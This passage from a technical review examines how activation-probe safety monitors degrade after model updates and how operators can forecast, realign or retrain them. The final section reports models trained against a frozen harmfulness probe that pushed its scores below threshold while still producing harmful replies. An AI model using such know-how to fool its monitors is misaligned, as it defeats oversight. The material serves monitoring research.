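Duan had set a gain of 0.05 as the threshold for success, and the predictor passed three of the four tests. It failed the test that left one model out, which matters most to an operator whose model is not in the benchmark. There were only two models, so the predictor was trained on a single model in that test and had no information about how losses vary between models. For a new model, a lookup table is nearly as good as the predictor.

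The largest gain was on an unseen family of updates, but that test was probably easier than it seems. The benchmark counts separate and merged LoRA adapters as two families, although they damage almost the same probes. When one family was held out, the other was still in the training data, and the predictor's inputs include each adapter's purpose, which is the same in both versions. The predictor could therefore have matched each held-out case to the same adapter in its other version, while the lookup tables had to fall back on broader averages. Holding out both versions together would be a fairer test.

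Most of the predictor's accuracy comes from its simplest inputs. In a separate comparison, a predictor given only the description of the case reached a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other inputs raised it only to 0.703.

In practice, the predictor helps decide what to test first. If a company can retest only 30% of its cases, testing those with the highest predicted risk finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than simpler selection methods do. Random selection would find 30% of them on average. A perfect ranking would find nearly all of them, because about 30% of the cases in the benchmark had big drops.

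That gain is weak evidence about how well the predictor works on refusal probes. Only 50 of the benchmark's 768 big drops involved refusal-compliance probes, so most of the failures caught must have been in other monitors. In addition, the predictor forecasts a probe's AUC on prompt labels, not how well the probe will predict refusals.

### Forecasting behaviour from the training data

To forecast refusals, an operator would have to predict how training will change the model itself. The closest attempt is the *DataShield* score described earlier, which projects each training reply onto a compliance direction found before training. The score was good at picking out the harmless examples that weaken refusals most, but it only ranks examples within a dataset and does not predict the refusal rate that the whole dataset will produce.

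A projection of this kind is only useful if the direction still matters after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors, which represent character traits, could still steer a model's behaviour after all the later phases of training, even when they were found early in pretraining. Refusal is a harder case, because the base model's refusal direction had almost no control over the chat model in Du, Li and colleagues' experiment.

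Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, skip the search for a direction and use the average activation of the training data. They run the $n$ training examples through the original model, average the activations at the last token, and add a multiple of that average to the model's activations when it answers test questions:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \tilde h(x) = h(x) + \alpha\,\bar h$$

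They do this at every layer and treat the resulting behaviour as a forecast of how the trained model will behave. On Qwen3-14B, a forecast took 18–27% as much computing time as the training. The table compares forecast and actual rates of unsafe replies after training; the rate before training was 40.8%.

| Training data | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, including safety topics | 47.3% | 41.9% |
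| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 52.1% | 44.9% |
| Secure code | 45.1% | 47.9% |
| Insecure code | 44.9% | 45.4% |

The forecasts were right that unsafe replies would increase in all four cases, but wrong that both instruction sets would do more damage than either code set. In fact, both code sets did more damage. The average error was 4.0 points, barely better than the 4.2 points from forecasting no change. Wang, Xu and colleagues also chose $\alpha$ by taking the best result over a range of values, which an operator with no trained model to compare against may be unable to do.

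The method's forecasts were further off for harmless preferences. Training on one dataset raised the share of replies naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the method had forecast 22.0%. It also forecast that the share naming New York City as a favourite place would rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but training cut it to 3.4%.

Another approach is to have a language model read the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy. Leading models that only read a sample of the data and gave a probability had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.65.

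Their own forecaster reached 0.801 on models and datasets it had not trained on. In this system, an AI auditor searches the dataset and writes a report, which a second model uses to score how strongly the data push towards each failure. A logistic regression combines the score for the failure in question, the highest score for any failure, how often that failure appeared in earlier training runs, and how often the target model already showed it.

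The last of these inputs, the original model's behaviour, had an AUC of only 0.410 on its own, so it was a poor guide to how training would change the model. Most of the useful information was in the data. An AUC of 0.80 is good enough for deciding which updates to test first, but about one in five pairs of a damaging and a harmless run would still be ranked in the wrong order. The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, covers only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and does not forecast a failure rate.

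People do worse than models at this. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine learning researchers to predict which behaviour a dataset would cause. Across 64 datasets, the researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%. The model did much better than the leading models in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, perhaps because picking out the behaviour a dataset causes is easier than judging whether a given behaviour will increase at all.

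In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use sparse autoencoders to list the concepts that distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones in preference data. Their analysis of Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, led them to find that a model became less resistant to jailbreaks after training on it. An operator can use such a list to see that refusals are at risk, but not to predict how many the model will lose.

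None of these methods can yet replace counting the updated model's refusals, so their forecasts are mainly useful for identifying risky updates to test first.

### Resetting the threshold

The repair that takes the least work is to choose a new threshold. The operator runs the saved harmless prompts through the updated model, scores them with the probe, and sets the threshold so that only the intended share of them score above it.

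This works well if the update moved every score by a similar amount. In the earlier example where all scores fell by 1, moving the threshold from 0 to −1 restores the original detection and false-alarm rates.

Changing a probe's threshold doesn't improve how well it ranks prompts. Suppose the AUC has fallen from 0.93 to 0.77, as it would after a 60° rotation in the Gaussian model. The operator can still set the false-alarm rate to 5%, but detection at that rate falls from 67% to 27%. Harmless prompts alone would not reveal the drop, so the operator also needs some harmful ones.

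A probe meant to predict refusals needs a different reference group: the requests that the updated model answers, whether or not they are harmful. Flagging one of these requests is a false alarm, so the operator has to identify them before choosing the threshold.

### Realigning the activations

Label-free realignment translates the updated model's activations back into the original model's. The operator runs the same prompts through both versions, which gives pairs of activations $h_i$ (original) and $h'_i$ (updated), and fits a map from the second to the first. The simplest choice is a linear map fitted by least squares:

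$$\min_{A,\,c}\ \sum_i \lVert A h'_i + c - h_i \rVert^2$$

The frozen probe then scores $A h' + c$ instead of $h'$. The prompts need no labels, but the operator must have the original model or its saved activations for the same prompts. If there are fewer prompts than activation dimensions, many maps fit the pairs perfectly, so the fit needs a restriction, such as a penalty on large entries in $A$.

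Writing out the new score shows what the repair does:

$$s = w\cdot(Ah' + c) + b = (A^{\top}w)\cdot h' + (w\cdot c + b)$$

The repaired probe is also a linear probe on the updated model, with weights $A^{\top}w$. If $A$ is fitted by least squares, these are exactly the weights that the operator would get by training a probe on the new activations to reproduce the old probe's scores, instead of the labels used in ordinary training.

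Duan fitted one map for each combination of model, update and layer, which all the probes at that layer could share. Duan then tested this on 216 cells, using prompts that were not used for fitting. In 105 cells the probe had not lost enough accuracy to need repair, and realignment repaired the probe in all of the other 111.

| Monitor | Cells that needed repair (of 54) | Original AUC | AUC after realignment |
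|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 51 | 0.855 | 0.853–0.861 |
| Harmfulness | 27 | 0.951 | 0.954–0.958 |
| High-stakes | 24 | not given | not given |
| Refusal-compliance | 9 | not given | not given |

The privacy probes are the most convincing case because they had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and regained almost all of it. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations. Both made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on pairing activations from the same prompt across the two model versions.

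The count of 111 out of 111 is less impressive than the AUCs, because Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUC or rose back above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.99 to 0.89 and recovered to 0.94 would count. Only nine of the repaired cells involved refusal-compliance probes.

Realignment only sometimes takes less work than retraining. An operator who kept the labelled training prompts can run them once through the updated model and train a new probe. Realignment is more useful if the labelled prompts are gone or belong to someone else.

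### Describing prompts by their distance from anchors

Realignment repairs a probe after an update. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes a probe that is less sensitive to updates in the first place. Bakker and Louizos choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and describe every other prompt by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors:

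$$r_j(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th anchor and $g$ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector. If a prompt's activation is $(1, 0)$ and the anchors' activations are $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, the prompt is represented by the angles 45° and 90°. The probe trains on these angles instead of the activation.

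They tested anchored probes on the refusal training described in the section on ordinary fine-tuning. They kept the anchors' activations from the original model and took only the test prompts' activations from the updated one. The table shows the range of average AUC losses over four training set-ups. Each single-layer row is an average over six layers, and the other anchored probes combine those six layers.

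| Probe | Loss on Qwen2.5-3B | Loss on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, single layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |
| Anchored, six layers, with anchors from the updated model | 0.032–0.065 | 0.002–0.015 |

The six-layer anchored probes did best, but the anchors may not be the main reason. On the 7B model, single-layer anchored probes lost more performance than standard ones, so combining layers seems to matter at least as much as anchoring. The right comparison would be a standard probe that uses all six layers.

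The 3B result is also weaker than it looks, because the anchored probes started at an AUC of 0.993, where a small drop in AUC corresponds to a large loss of separation. By the Gaussian formula, a drop of 0.033 to 0.042 from there reduces the distance between the classes by about 30%.

In the last row, recomputing the anchor activations with the updated model made little difference on the 7B model and sometimes made things worse on the 3B model. If the updates had only rotated all activations together, this should have removed most of the loss, because the angles between prompts and anchors would have stayed exactly the same. The updates must therefore have done more than rotate the activations as a block.

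### Moving a probe to another model family

An anchored probe can also be used on a model with a different number of layers or longer activations, because the number of angles depends only on the number of anchors. Bakker and Louizos tried this with probes that use a model's reply to predict whether Llama Guard would classify it as unsafe. They transferred whichever model's probe worked best on the other models for which they had labels.

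Within a group of six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, transferred probes had average AUCs of 0.864 and 0.836 on two sets of prompts, compared with 0.949 and 0.875 for anchored probes trained on the target model. Outside the group, transferred probes scored 0.792 and 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, but only 0.575 and 0.669 on GPT-OSS-20B. The newer models gave few unsafe replies on the first set (1.0–4.8%), so their AUC estimates for that set are noisy.

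A probe can transfer poorly even when the new model has the information it needs. Probes trained on other models could barely predict whether GPT-OSS would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUC of 0.524, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. Without labels from the new model, the operator can't tell whether the information is missing or the old probe just doesn't fit the new model.

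Transfer worked best for a much simpler behaviour, answering multiple-choice questions. At the last prompt token, transferred probes predicted the model's choice with an AUC of at least 0.983. This gives little reason to expect a refusal probe to transfer equally well, because developers disagree far more about what a model should refuse than about the answers to trivia questions.

### What realignment and anchoring cannot restore

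Even perfect realignment only restores the score each prompt had on the original model. The repaired probe therefore predicts the original model's refusals, and its predictions are right for the updated model only if both models refuse the same requests.

Realignment can make a refusal probe worse. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, the later layers of the original model favoured refusal words as the next token, but after harmful fine-tuning they favoured words of agreement and code. The updated activations still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so if the operator includes harmful prompts when fitting a linear map, the map could learn to turn the new pattern for those prompts back into the old one. The probe would then again predict refusals from a model that has stopped refusing.

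Some of the unrepaired probe's lower scores might have been correct. Asif and Amiri found that harmful prompts moved away from the original refusal directions as the model began to comply. A probe trained on behaviour labels may respond to that movement, but realignment would remove the movement as if it were an error. The operator should therefore check the predictions of both the repaired and unrepaired probes against the updated model's replies.

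Anchored probes have a similar problem. Their scores are useful after an update because they change little, but they can stay just as stable when the model's behaviour changes completely. The anchored probes in the table above kept their accuracy on prompt labels through training meant to teach the model to refuse, although the experiment did not test whether they predicted the new refusals.

Only labels from the updated model's own replies can reveal this kind of failure, but detecting a large change doesn't take many labels. Suppose an operator collects 20 replies to requests that the probe scores as near-certain refusals. If the model still refused 90% of such requests, fewer than one in 2,000 such samples would contain 12 or fewer refusals.

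### Retraining on new labels

If the check fails, the operator has to retrain the probe on behaviour labels from the updated model. To do this, the operator runs the model on a broad set of requests, judges each reply in full, and trains the probe on the activations that came before the replies. If the model seldom refuses, borderline requests are again the most useful ones to label.

The probe's old layer and token position may no longer be the best place to read. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can change where a search finds the refusal direction. In a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data, the researchers built the original model's refusal direction into the weights at the layer where the search now found refusal. This cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%. Because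 the old direction still had an effect at the new layer, the old probe is worth trying at other layers, as well as training new ones there.

### Models trained against a probe

All the updates discussed so far changed a probe's accuracy as a side effect. A developer can also use a probe's score as a training signal, which directly rewards changes to what the probe reads.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, tested this on two models that rarely refuse. One was a Llama 3 8B chat model with its refusals removed, and the other was an early Mistral 7B chat model that had no safety training. A probe scored each token of the model's replies, with a score $z$ above 0 meaning harmful, and training reduced the average of

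$$\max(0,\ 1 + z)$$

over those tokens. The loss is zero once every token scores −1 or lower. A second term kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original's.

When the model was trained against a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero but the replies stayed harmful, with harmfulness scores above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless text had fallen together until the average score for harmful text was below the threshold. The two classes were still separate, so the failure was mostly the shift of all scores described earlier. A new threshold might have made the probe useful again, at least until the model was trained against it further.

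The researchers also tried updating the probe after each training step. The replies then became much less harmful, and the probe's weights rotated by up to about 90° from their original direction. If the boundary between the classes rotated as far, the original probe would have done no better than chance. Yet new probes trained on the final models had AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models.

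These AUCs come from a fixed collection of harmful and harmless texts. They show that the trained models still represent harm in text they read, but they don't measure how well a probe predicts what the models will write. In one example, the model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a harmless recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb".

The models often reinterpreted requests in this way. Some replies looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many others, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition. At most 1% were explicit refusals, partly because neither starting model tended to refuse and the training included no refusals to imitate. A model that already tended to refuse might have kept doing so.

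The refusal direction also played little part in the new behaviour. Removing refusal directions from the trained models changed harmfulness by −0.03 to +0.07, whereas the same procedure raised it from 0.09 to 0.76 in the standard Llama model. A probe that reads the original refusal direction would therefore predict poorly which harmful requests these models will fulfil.

A related ICML 2026 paper, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, reports the same pattern. Frozen probes failed, updated probes tracked the direction as it moved, and the models reinterpreted harmful requests or changed the subject. The set-up is so similar that the paper adds little independent evidence.

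"Refuse" and "comply" are the wrong pair of labels for a model like this. Matching replies against a list of refusal phrases would classify the recipe as an answer to the bomb request, while a safety judge would group it with real refusals. Before training another probe, the operator has to decide which outcome it should predict, and label harmless reinterpretations and broken replies separately from refusals and harmful help.
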